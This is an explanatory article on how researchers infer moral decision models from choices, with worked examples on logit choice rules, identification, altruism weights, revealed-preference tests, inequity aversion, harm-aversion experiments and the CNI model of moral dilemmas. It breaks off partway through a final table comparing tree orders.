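# Inferring moral decision models from choices and comparing them across people, groups and AI models

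## What a moral decision model is and how choices reveal one

A moral decision model is a formula that gives the probability of each choice an agent (a person, group or AI model) could make in a moral decision. The formula contains a few adjustable numbers, called weights. Each weight represents how strongly one consideration, such as the number of lives saved or the breaking of a rule, affects the choice. Researchers usually infer the weights from the agent's choices rather than asking the agent for them. They search for the weights that would make those choices most probable, then check the result against further choices that they had set aside.

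### Building the model from one dilemma

Suppose a coastguard captain receives two distress calls, the first from a yacht with one person aboard and the second from a yacht with three. She can reach only one yacht in time. The rules of her service require her to answer calls in the order they arrive, so she would have to break this rule to save three people instead of one.

To model her choice, a researcher first describes each option by its features, the properties that might matter to the decision. With two features, lives saved and rules broken, keeping to the rule becomes (1, 0) and breaking it becomes (3, 1). This description leaves a lot out. The captain may have a friend on the first yacht, for example, and a model with no feature for friendship can't represent that. Researchers also have to decide how detailed the features should be. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision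 Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses answers from the Moral Machine, a website that collected judgments on dilemmas for self-driving cars, and recodes the characters in those dilemmas into more abstract features. A female doctor, for instance, counts once under "female" and once under "doctor".

Each feature then gets a weight, which is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to an option's score. Let a life saved add 1 and a broken rule take away 1. The utility function is the part of the model that combines features and weights into a score, and the simplest one just adds:

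utility = (weight on lives × lives saved) − (weight on the rule × rules broken)

Keeping to the rule scores 1 and breaking it scores 3 − 1 = 2. The difference of 1 favours breaking the rule, but real agents do not pick the higher-scoring option every time, so the model needs a choice rule to turn scores into probabilities. The usual one is the logit rule, which computer scientists also call the Boltzmann rule:

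probability of breaking the rule = 1 / (1 + e^(−precision × difference in utility))

Precision is a number, zero or greater, that sets how reliably the agent picks the option with the higher utility. If the utility of breaking the rule is 1 higher than that of keeping it, the captain breaks it 73% of the time at precision 1 and 95% of the time at precision 3. At precision 0, she breaks it 50% of the time, whatever the utilities.

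The logit curve can be derived from a random-utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. In this model, each option's utility has a part that the researcher can calculate and a part that only the agent knows, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities have exactly the logit form, and precision is 1 divided by the scale of the hidden parts. On this account, the captain's choices look random only because she has reasons that the researcher cannot see. Others read the same formula as a description of mistakes, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it a form of "noisy optimality".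 Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that the fitted precision cannot show which reading is right. It measures how closely choices follow the modelled scores, whatever causes them to depart from those scores.

Abels and colleagues also add a lapse rate, the share of choices that the agent makes at random regardless of the scores. A lapse rate of 10% would lower the captain's 95% to about 91%. Without this parameter, one careless answer to an easy question can lower the estimated precision of all the other answers.

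The modeler still has to choose a formula. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares 526 candidate utility functions, generated by switching 17 algebraic settings on or off, such as whether gains and losses get separate weights. The effect of such choices is clearest in a large data set. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) fitted several models to 80% of about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions on which pedestrians an empty car should spare, then tested each model on the rest. A model that gave every character the same weight predicted 57% of the held-out choices. Giving each kind of character its own weight raised this to 73%, and adding two features, one for pedestrians who cross illegally and one for having to swerve, raised it to 76%. A far more flexible neural network with the same inputs reached 77%.

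So a short additive formula did almost as well, on average, as a flexible method could, but it was badly wrong in some cases. In one dilemma, the car had to swerve into a cat crossing legally to spare a pregnant woman crossing illegally. The formula predicted that 41% of respondents would spare the woman, but 78% did. Its penalties for illegal crossing and for swerving lowered the prediction, while most respondents evidently ignored both factors when choosing between a human and an animal. To correct this, Agrawal and colleagues added features for the type of dilemma, such as "humans versus animals", which raised accuracy to 77.1%.

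### From choices to weights

So far we have used known weights to predict choices. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call this a forward model. They call the reverse, inferring from observed choices what produced them, an inverse model. This inference depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of the agent's actual choices under a given set of weights.

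Say the captain meets the same kind of dilemma three times, always two extra lives against one broken rule. She breaks the rule twice and keeps to it once. Hold precision and the weight on lives at 1, and compare two candidates for the weight on the rule, 1 and 3. With a rule weight of 1, the utility difference is 2 − 1 = 1 and the model gives a 73% chance of breaking the rule each time. With a rule weight of 3 the difference is 2 − 3 = −1 and the chance is 27%. The likelihood is the product over the three choices:

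- rule weight 1: 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.14
- rule weight 3: 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.05

The lower weight makes her choices 2.7 times as probable. A computer would search all possible values and find the highest likelihood at a rule weight of about 1.3, where the predicted chance of breaking the rule is two in three, the same as the rate in her choices. The procedure is the same with many features and many choices, and standard software for logistic regression can carry it out. Agrawal and colleagues fitted their weights this way.

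Three choices are weak evidence, and a researcher may already know something about coastguard captains. A prior expresses that knowledge as a probability for each candidate before the researcher sees any choices. The posterior is the probability of each candidate after the choices. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the two rule weights start out equally probable, the posterior for the lower one is 73%. If the researcher expects captains to be strict and gives the lower weight a prior of only 20%, the same three choices raise it to 40%, so the higher weight is still more probable. After thirty choices in the same two-to-one proportion, the posterior for the lower weight passes 99.9% under either prior.

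The prior therefore matters most when answers are few. Kim and colleagues assumed that people's weights follow a normal distribution around their group's average, so their model treats extreme moral views as rare before anyone has answered a question. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) suspects that they chose this distribution mainly for convenience and questions whether it describes a society accurately.

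A posterior also shows how uncertain an estimate is, which a single best estimate does not. Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and decision habits together for AI models playing games about shared resources. In such games, a model might contribute little to the common pot because it gives little weight to the other player's payoff, or because it fails to plan beyond the current round. When its choices fit both explanations about equally well, the posterior spreads over both.

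### Identification

The weights in a moral decision model are identified if an unlimited number of choices of the kind collected would determine a single set of weights. Sometimes they are not identified, and more than one set would fit the choices no matter how many were collected.

Suppose that in a questionnaire, every option that saves one more life also breaks one more rule. One candidate model puts a weight of 3 on lives and 1 on the rule, and another puts 5 on lives and 3 on the rule. Both give a utility difference of 2 for one extra life and one extra broken rule (3 − 1 and 5 − 3), so they make the same predictions for every question of this kind, as the first two rows below show for precision 1. Their predictions differ only in the last row, where the question doesn't follow this pattern.

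| Extra lives saved | Extra rules broken | Chance of breaking the rules, weights (3, 1) | Chance of breaking the rules, weights (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

The two candidate models would fit a million answers to questions like those in the first two rows equally well, but they predict different answers to a question in which saving one life requires breaking two rules. Whether choices can identify the right model therefore depends on the design of the questions, and experimenters design them with this in mind. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a study in which participants judged how blameworthy it was to accept money for giving a stranger painful electric shocks. The experimenters varied the money and the shocks independently so that they could estimate the effect of each on blame.

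Some ambiguities remain however the questionnaire is designed. Adding 10 to the scores of both options doesn't change the choices, because the logit rule uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the weights while halving the precision changes nothing either, so researchers fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the weights sum to one. These ambiguities are harmless as long as everyone remembers the convention, but other assumptions are riskier. A researcher with the flawed questionnaire could assume that a life is worth 3 and would then recover a rule weight of 1, but that answer would come from the assumption rather than from the captain. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still mislead about behaviour in changed circumstances, as happens in the last row of the table.

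### The "as if" reading

Under the model, the captain chooses as if she counted lives, subtracted penalties and consulted a probability curve, but the fitting procedure does not require her to actually do so. Abels and colleagues similarly caution that a language model's logit pattern may arise from imperfect reasoning in a system that never computes the modelled values.

The distinction matters in practice because two different processes can produce the same weight. Yu and colleagues review experiments in which people traded money for themselves against electric shocks to either themselves or a stranger. On average, people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. The fitted weight, which the researchers call harm aversion, is an exchange rate between money and pain. The weight for the stranger would be high if people cared a lot about the stranger's pain, or if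 they valued money less when they earned it by hurting someone. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but brain scans favoured the second. The more a person's weight for the stranger exceeded their weight for themselves, the less a region involved in valuing rewards responded to money gained from shocking others. No region's response to pain varied with this difference.

Kim and colleagues suggest that their model represents how people resolve dilemmas, as well as predicting their choices. As support, they report that 1,727 American respondents took longer to answer dilemmas for which the model gave probabilities near 50%. This is some support, but almost any method of deciding will be slower on close calls, so the result does little to show that people add up weighted features.

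### Where the approach came from and what it is for

The earliest source of this approach is economics, where revealed preference is the practice of inferring what agents want from what they choose. It relies on a mathematical result, summarised by Ho and Griffiths, that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, some utility function describes them. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) first tests whether AI models' answers are consistent enough, then fits weights only for the seven models that passed. Random-utility models, which came after revealed preference, allow for inconsistency by adding the hidden part of utility. In psychology, John Mikhail and others recast moral dilemmas as trade-offs within a utility function from the 2000s onwards. Kim and colleagues built on a 2017 theory by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum of how people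 learn moral principles from those around them.

Computer scientists reached much the same model by a different route. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) from an agent's behaviour over a sequence of steps, where each action affects what the agent can do next. The captain's dilemma is the special case with a single step. Identifying the reward was difficult from the start, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. Ng and Russell picked a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin, which suits flawless demonstrations better than human ones. A Bayesian version from 2007 used priors and posteriors instead. Brian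 Ziebart and colleagues then looked for the behaviour that matched the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible, which again gave the logit rule. Rawat and Rust report that this method predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes when applied to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

One use of moral decision models is to explain people's choices. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, for example, fits a weight for how far a participant favors protecting the worst-off individual over keeping the group's total harm low. Another use is to represent people in a decision aid, where software applies weights inferred from human choices. Kim and colleagues consider this for self-driving cars, though they leave open how to combine the weights of people who disagree. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) looks at kidney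 allocation.

The newest use is auditing an AI model to find out which priorities its choices reflect. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger language models come closer to human preferences on the self-driving-car dilemmas. An audit is most useful if the weights also hold outside the test, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models and predicted 94% of held-out choices of the same kind, but reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. Abels and colleagues found that weights from standard preference tests did not consistently predict what language models did in three games about shared resources, but that decision models fitted to choices in one game had some predictive value in the others.

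## Measuring the weight on other people's welfare

The coastguard captain had nothing of her own at stake. When an agent's own interests are in play, the central quantity is its altruism weight, the share of weight it puts on another person's payoff as against its own. Writing w for this weight, the simplest utility function is

utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

A selfish agent has a w of 0, and an agent with a w of 0.5 counts the two payoffs equally. An agent with a negative w is spiteful and benefits from the other's loss. The formula comes from Gary Becker's 1974 model of altruism, which *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021) treats as a special case of a more general function. Much of the evidence on w comes from dictator games, in which one participant divides money with a stranger who has no say.

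### Bracketing the weight

Suppose a participant holds $20 and a stranger holds $2. She can give up $2, and the experimenter will top up her gift so that the stranger receives $6. Giving costs her 2 × (1 − w) in utility and adds 6 × w, so she gives if 6w is larger than 2(1 − w), which means a w above 0.25. In general, an agent who can pay c to give b does so only if

w > c / (b + c)

If the same $6 costs her $4 instead, the threshold rises to 4/10, or 0.40. If she accepted the first offer but refuses this one, her altruism weight lies between 0.25 and 0.40. A third offer, $3 for $6, would split this range at 0.33.

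This reasoning assumes that she always picks the option with the higher utility. Under the logit rule with a precision of 1 and payoffs in dollars, a participant whose true weight is 0.35 accepts the first offer 69% of the time and refuses the second 62% of the time, so she gives both of the answers her weight predicts only 43% of the time. Experimenters therefore ask many questions at different prices and search for the most probable w, as they would for the captain's rule weight.

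The bracket also depends on how much the participant has relative to the stranger. She always has more, $16 against $8 even after the more expensive gift, and she might be less generous to someone richer than herself. Her gift also need not come from altruism. A donor who considers what she would earn if everyone gave as she does also stops giving above some price, and van Leeuwen and Alger show that dictator games cannot distinguish her from an altruist.

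### The social value orientation slider

In 2011, Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf turned questions like these into a short standard test, the social value orientation slider. Each of its six main questions offers nine pairs of payoffs for oneself and another person, spaced evenly between two endpoints. Someone with the additive utility function above always does best at one of the endpoints, so for her each question works as a single bracketing question. In the table, the first number in each pair is her own payoff.

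| One endpoint | Other endpoint | Moving from the first to the second | She moves if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (85, 15) | (85, 85) | pays 0 to give 70 | above 0 |
| (85, 15) | (50, 100) | pays 35 to give 85 | above 0.29 |
| (100, 50) | (85, 85) | pays 15 to give 35 | above 0.30 |
| (100, 50) | (50, 100) | pays 50 to give 50 | above 0.50 |
| (85, 85) | (50, 100) | pays 35 to give 15 | above 0.70 |
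| (100, 50) | (85, 15) | pays 15 to take away 35 | below −0.75 |

To score the test, the researcher averages the six payoffs she chose for herself and the six she chose for the other person, then converts the two averages into an angle:

angle = arctan((mean payoff to other − 50) / (mean payoff to self − 50))

A participant with a w of 0.35 takes (85, 85) three times, (100, 50) twice and (50, 100) once. Her averages are 84.2 for herself and 75.8 for the other person, so her angle is the arctangent of 25.8/34.2, about 37°. A selfish participant scores somewhere between −8° and 8°, depending on what she chooses in the question where giving the other person more doesn't reduce her own payoff. The test classes people as competitive below −12.04°, individualistic from there to 22.45°, prosocial up to 57.15° and altruistic above that.

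Under additive utility, every weight between 0.30 and 0.50 produces the same angle, 37°, so the angle is a coarser measure of altruism than it looks. A participant who always picks the most equal split gets almost the same score, 37.5°, for a different reason. The slider has nine further questions to separate people who want equal payoffs from people who want a large total.

### Equality against efficiency

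The constant-elasticity utility function, usually shortened to CES, has a separate parameter for this difference:

utility = [(1 − w) × own^ρ + w × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) can be at most 1, where the formula reduces to the additive one. As ρ falls, the agent cares more about the smaller payoff, and when ρ is very negative, the agent cares only about that payoff. For small transfers between people with equal payoffs, w has the same meaning as before, so the agent gives if w is above c/(b + c). When payoffs are unequal, the decision also depends on ρ.

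Changes in the price of giving reveal ρ. The table shows what share of a budget each of two people keeps for themselves, when both have an altruism weight of 0.4.

| Cost of giving the other person $1 | Share kept, ρ = 0.5 | Share kept, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 43% | 68% |
| $1 | 69% | 55% |
| $3 | 87% | 41% |

The person with the positive ρ gives more when giving is cheap, because her money does the most good then, while the person with the negative ρ spends more on the other when giving is expensive, because it takes more money to keep the two payoffs close. A questionnaire that offered only one-for-one splits could not identify the two parameters separately, because at a price of $1, someone with a ρ of −1 and an altruism weight of only 0.16 would also keep 69%.

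Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving in this way. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous fellow student. A token might be worth three points if the student kept it and one if she gave it away, or the reverse. Most students made eight of these decisions, and 34 made eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision per student. When a token was worth the same to both students, students gave away 23% of the money on average, close to the figure in earlier dictator games.

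Individual students differed widely. Forty (23%) kept everything in every question, 25 (14%) always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 (6%) gave the tokens to whoever would get more points for them. Andreoni and Miller sorted the remaining students by which of these three patterns their choices most resembled, and fitted one CES function to each group. The altruism weights were 0.24 for the nearly selfish group, 0.35 for the near-equalisers and 0.42 for those who nearly maximised the total. The near-equalisers had a ρ of −0.35, while the nearly selfish group and the near-maximisers had values of 0.62 and 0.67. These last two groups therefore responded similarly to prices and differed mainly in how much they cared about the other person.

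Eight choices per person are few for estimating two parameters, so pooling students into groups was a compromise. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had 76 Berkeley undergraduates choose by picking points on a graph, which was fast enough to collect 50 choices from each. Twenty of the 76 were perfectly selfish. After removing consistently selfish students and those whose choices were too erratic to fit, the researchers estimated w and ρ separately for each of the remaining 45. Of these, 22 had a ρ between 0.1 and 0.9, which favours a larger total, and 14 had moderately negative values, which favour equality. The other nine were close to one of the textbook cases, including five who spent a fixed share of the budget on the other person whatever the price.

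In both experiments the giver was also one of the two people paid, so ρ reflects both her view of fairness between people and her feelings about her own share. The published article, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), adds an experiment with budgets for three people, which separates how the giver trades her own payoff against others' from how she trades the others' payoffs against each other.

### Checking that a utility function exists

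Fitting software will return a w and a ρ for anyone, including a person who answers at random. Before interpreting these estimates, a researcher can check whether any sensible utility function could have produced the choices, usually by testing them against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

Two of Andreoni and Miller's budgets illustrate it. Both had 60 tokens. On the first, a token was worth 2 points to the student who held it and 1 point to the other if she passed it. On the second, these values were reversed. Suppose a student makes these choices:

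- First budget: she holds 10 tokens and passes 50, for payoffs of 20 to herself and 50 to the other.
- Second budget: she holds 50 tokens and passes 10, for payoffs of 50 to herself and 20 to the other.

On the first budget, she could have had (50, 20) by holding 25 tokens and passing 20, with 15 tokens left over. She chose (20, 50), so she apparently prefers it. On the second budget, (20, 50) would have used only 45 tokens, yet she chose (50, 20). No utility function that rises with both payoffs can fit both choices. GARP rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of several choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if choices from such budgets satisfy GARP, some well-behaved utility function fits them exactly.

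A student's choices can also violate GARP only slightly, so researchers measure how severe the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index is the fraction to which every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. In the example, each rejected option cost 45 of the 60 tokens, so the index is 45/60, or 0.75. Andreoni and Miller used 0.95 as the threshold for consistency. Of their 176 students, 18 violated GARP at least once, but only three fell below 0.95. Most of the others would have been consistent after a tiny change to one choice. The paper's headline figure, that over 98% of students chose consistently, includes the 15 students with smaller violations. About 90% had no violations.

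The students did well compared with people choosing at random. In Andreoni and Miller's simulations, 78% of random choosers violated GARP on the eight budgets and 95% did on the eleven. But the efficiency index is lenient when there are few questions. Fisman and colleagues found that random choosers facing eight random budgets scored 0.91 on average, not far below the pass mark.

With 50 budgets, random choosers had an average consistency score of only 0.60, and the students were less consistent too. Only eight of the 76 had no violations, and all eight kept everything every time. Still, 54 students scored above 0.90, compared with only 12 of 25,000 simulated random choosers. Most students therefore behaved approximately as if they had a stable trade-off between their own payoff and a stranger's. A minority did not, so weights fitted to their choices would mean little.

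A perfectly selfish person easily passes GARP, so the test doesn't show whether someone is altruistic. Passing also doesn't confirm the CES formula, because many other functions could fit the same choices.

### Being ahead and being behind

The CES function assumes that an agent never minds another person gaining. Andreoni and Miller tested this assumption with the group that had faced eleven budgets. In five more questions, the division of points was fixed, and each student chose only how much a point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In the most unequal question, the student had 10 points and the other student had 130, so lowering the value of a point by one cent cost her 10 cents and the other student $1.30. Eight of the 34 students chose less than 10 cents in at least one question, mostly when they had fewer points than the other student.

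Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequity aversion has room for such choices. It starts with the agent's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for any gap:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which the agent is behind) − β × (amount by which it is ahead)

When the agent is ahead, this simplifies to (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff, so β is the agent's altruism weight. When the agent is behind, this weight is −α. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that both penalties are positive and that α is at least as large as β. Their agent therefore helps people who have less and would give up some of its own payoff to reduce the payoffs of people who have more.

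Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 model keeps separate weights for being ahead and behind but lets either be positive or negative. A reciprocity term lowers the weight on the other person if that person has behaved badly. The three columns below show the predictions of a plain altruist with a constant weight of 0.3, a Fehr–Schmidt agent with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.3, and a Charness–Rabin agent with a weight of 0.3 when ahead and 0.1 when behind, each reduced by 0.2 if the other person has behaved badly.

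| Choice (own payoff, other's payoff) | Plain altruist | Fehr–Schmidt | Charness–Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead: from (10, 2) to (9, 5) | gives | gives | gives |
| Ahead: the same, after bad behaviour | gives | gives | refuses |
| Behind: from (5, 8) to (4, 12) | gives | refuses | refuses |
| Behind: from (5, 8) to (5, 12) | gives | refuses | gives |

Questions in which the participant is ahead and the other person has done nothing cannot tell the models apart. The free gift in the last row is especially useful, because only someone who dislikes being behind would refuse it.

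Andreoni and Miller's lopsided question is an even stricter test of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Each cent off the value of a point narrows the gap by $1.20 and costs the student 10 cents. Because the formula is linear, anyone with an α above 10/120, or about 0.08, should reduce the value to zero. But 27 of the 34 students left it at 10 cents, and only one ever chose zero. Most of these students seem to have minded being behind very little, and those who did mind reduced the value by much less than a linear penalty implies.

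By contrast, van Leeuwen and Alger found that many subjects were averse to being behind. They estimated α and β for each subject from 18 two-player games. The results may differ because a player in these games can fall behind because of the other player's actions, so resentment of those actions may add to dislike of the gap.

### Trading money against pain

Welfare includes more than money. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the experiments on money and electric shocks that Yu and colleagues review. The experiment had 80 pairs of participants, according to a press release carried by PsyPost. One member of each pair chose between options such as 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. Half the choices were about shocks to the chooser and half were about shocks to the other participant, but the chooser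 always got the money. The choices were secret, and the experimenters carried out one of them.

The fitted formula, as Yu and colleagues give it, scores the more harmful option by

utility of harm = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

and feeds the score into the logit rule. The parameter κ (kappa) is the harm-aversion weight, estimated once for shocks to oneself and once for shocks to the other person. Rearranging the formula gives the bracketing rule again: the chooser turns down the extra money if κ is above money / (money + shocks). In the example, the harmful option brings £5 more and 3 more shocks, so someone who refuses it has a κ above 5/8, or 0.63.

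Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* reports that participants gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the other person. They wanted 30p for each additional shock to themselves and 50p for each additional shock to the other person. The formula cannot produce this gap between what participants gave up to prevent a shock and what they wanted for accepting one, because it puts the same price on a shock whether the chooser is removing it or adding it.

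A price of 20p corresponds to a κ of 0.17 and a price of 40p to a κ of 0.29. These values are not comparable to altruism weights because they depend on the unit of money. With money in pence instead of pounds, the same prices would give 0.95 and 0.98. κ for oneself can be compared with κ for the other person, since both use the same units. Researchers call it hyperaltruism when κ is higher for the other person than for oneself.

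If people valued a stranger's welfare above their own, they should also be willing to suffer for a stranger's benefit. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 63 participants. In each of four conditions, participants accepted or rejected the same 100 offers, which paired up to $2 with a shock of varying strength. The conditions differed in who got the money and who got the shock. The last column shows how heavily the fitted model weighted harm relative to reward.

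| Who gets the shock | Who gets the money | Weight on harm ÷ weight on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | below 1 |
| Other | Self | about 1 |
| Other | Other | about 1 |
| Self | Other | above 1 |

Participants accepted fewer offers when a stranger took the shock for their profit than when they took it themselves, replicating Crockett and colleagues' result. But they accepted the fewest when they had to take the shock so that a stranger could profit. The people most reluctant to hurt others for money were not especially willing to be hurt for others' benefit. Volz and colleagues describe their participants as egoistically biased altruists.

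The ratios also suggest that the weight on a stranger's welfare changes with what the agent is asked to do, which is a problem for any single altruism weight. Suppose each participant had fixed weights for her own pain, her own money, the stranger's pain and the stranger's money. The two middle rows have the same ratio and differ only in who gets the money, so her own money and the stranger's must weigh about the same. The first and last rows also differ only in who gets the money, so their ratios should match too, but the first is below 1 and the last is above it. This argument is rough, because the ratios are group averages and one of the comparisons rests on a difference too small to detect.

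The middle rows also bear on the explanation of hyperaltruism. The brain scans that Yu and colleagues reviewed suggested that money loses its appeal when it comes from hurting someone. Yet participants were about as cautious when the stranger received both the shock and the money as when they would have profited from the shock themselves. Volz and colleagues suggest that this caution may partly reflect uncertainty about how much a shock would hurt another person.

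Later studies found the effect in some settings but not in others. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants who only imagined the shocks and the money chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and in 37% when the shocks were for themselves. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that the difference between self and stranger practically disappeared when more shocks meant losing less money rather than gaining more. In *Social discounting of pain*, people showed more concern for the pain of someone close to them than for their own, but this concern fell steeply as social distance increased.

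## Separating consequences from duties in answers to moral dilemmas

In most dilemmas in moral psychology, as in the coastguard captain's, someone can save more people only by breaking a rule. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the respondent can pull a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one. Psychologists usually classify pulling the switch as utilitarian, because it has the better outcome, and refusing to pull it as deontological, because that follows a duty or moral norm, here the norm against killing.

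### What a trolley answer leaves open

Someone who pulls the switch may care about the number of deaths, have little regard for the norm against killing, or simply prefer acting to doing nothing. Her choice doesn't show which of these motives she has, because acting always has the better outcome and always breaks the norm.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each choose to act in 44% of dilemmas like the trolley problem. A researcher can distinguish them by giving them three other versions of the dilemma.

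| Kind of dilemma | Ada acts | Ben acts | Cleo acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits of acting exceed costs | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | 14% | 0% | 44% |
| Norm demands acting, benefits exceed costs | 79% | 100% | 44% |
| Norm demands acting, costs exceed benefits | 49% | 56% | 44% |

Cleo acts equally often in every kind of dilemma, so neither outcomes nor norms affect her answers. Ben always acts when outcomes and norms both favour acting, and never acts when both oppose it. Ada falls between them. A researcher who saw only the first row would call all three equally utilitarian.

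### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed adding the second row, in which acting breaks a norm and also makes things worse. Such dilemmas are congruent, meaning that the norm and the consequences favour the same answer. Conway and Gawronski analysed the answers with process dissociation, a technique that psychologists also use to study memory. In their version, the consequences decide an answer with probability U. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability D. If neither does, the respondent acts. The chance of acting is therefore

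- norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs: U + (1 − U)(1 − D)
- norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits: (1 − U)(1 − D)

U is the difference between the two rates. For Ada, it is 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. Dividing her second rate by 1 − U gives 1 − D = 0.14/0.70 = 0.20, so her D is 0.80.

The same calculation gives Cleo a U of 0 and a D of 0.56, although norms have no effect on her answers. The norm forbids acting in both versions, so the method counts any reluctance to act as respect for the norm. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, acknowledge this flaw in the earlier method. They add that in dilemmas where the norm demands action, the method would instead count reluctance to act as disregard for the norm.

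### The CNI model

To address this problem, Gawronski, Conway and three colleagues introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). They wrote six basic dilemmas, each in four versions matching the four rows above. In most versions where the norm demands action, someone else is about to break it and the respondent can stop them.

One of the six is about a police officer and a suspect, as Baron and Goodwin (2020) describe in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. The last column shows how often the 201 participants in the first study accepted the action.

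| Action | Suspect's crime | Norm favours | Consequences favour | Accepted the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture the suspect | Kidnapping children | Not acting | Acting | 66% |
| Torture the suspect | Stealing paintings | Not acting | Not acting | 16% |
| Stop a partner's torture | Stealing paintings | Acting | Acting | 68% |
| Stop a partner's torture | Kidnapping children | Acting | Not acting | 44% |

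The model treats each answer as the end of a path through a tree with up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the consequences decide, and the respondent picks the option with the better outcome.
2. If they don't, the norm decides with probability N, and the respondent does what it asks.
3. If neither decides, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

C and N run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean greater sensitivity to consequences or norms. For I the neutral value is 0.5. Anything above it is a general preference for inaction, and anything below it is a preference for action. Multiplying along each path and adding the paths that end in action gives the four equations for the chance of acting:

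- norm forbids, benefits exceed costs: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- norm forbids, costs exceed benefits: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- norm demands, benefits exceed costs: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- norm demands, costs exceed benefits: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Ada's parameters are C = 0.30, N = 0.50 and I = 0.60. The norm determines her answer with probability 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, and she reaches the third step and acts with probability 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.14. Her four rates are therefore 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44; 0.14; 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.79; and 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49.

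### Recovering the parameters from the answers

A researcher who knows only the four rates can work backwards:

- C is the effect of changing the consequences while the norm stays the same: 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30.
- Changing the norm while the consequences stay the same raises the rate by (1 − C)N. This is 0.79 − 0.44 = 0.35, so N = 0.35/0.70 = 0.50.
- The second rate is what remains for the third step: 0.14 = 0.70 × 0.50 × (1 − I), so I = 0.60.

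Because the model describes four rates with only three parameters, it requires the consequences to change the rate of acting by the same amount whether the norm forbids or demands the action. For Ada, the two differences are 0.44 − 0.14 and 0.79 − 0.49, both 0.30. When real answers depart from this pattern, software finds the best-fitting parameters and tests whether the departure is larger than would be expected by chance.

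The model predicts that consequences change the rate of acting equally whether the norm forbids or demands action. In the torture dilemma, they changed it by 49 percentage points when the norm forbade acting and by only 24 when the norm demanded it. In some of the other dilemmas, the change was larger when the norm demanded acting. Averaged over all six dilemmas, the two differences were 22 and 19 points, and the model fitted the study's data well. A good fit to the pooled answers therefore doesn't mean that the model fits each dilemma.

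### Putting norms first

The tree starts with consequences, but it could equally start with norms. In that case, the norm determines the answer with probability N, and the consequences determine it with probability (1 − N)C. With Ada's rates, N equals the full effect of changing the norm, 0.35. Changing the consequences still changes the rate by 0.30, so C = 0.30/(1 − 0.35) = 0.46. I stays at 0.60.

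| Order of the tree | C | N | I | Predicted rates of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
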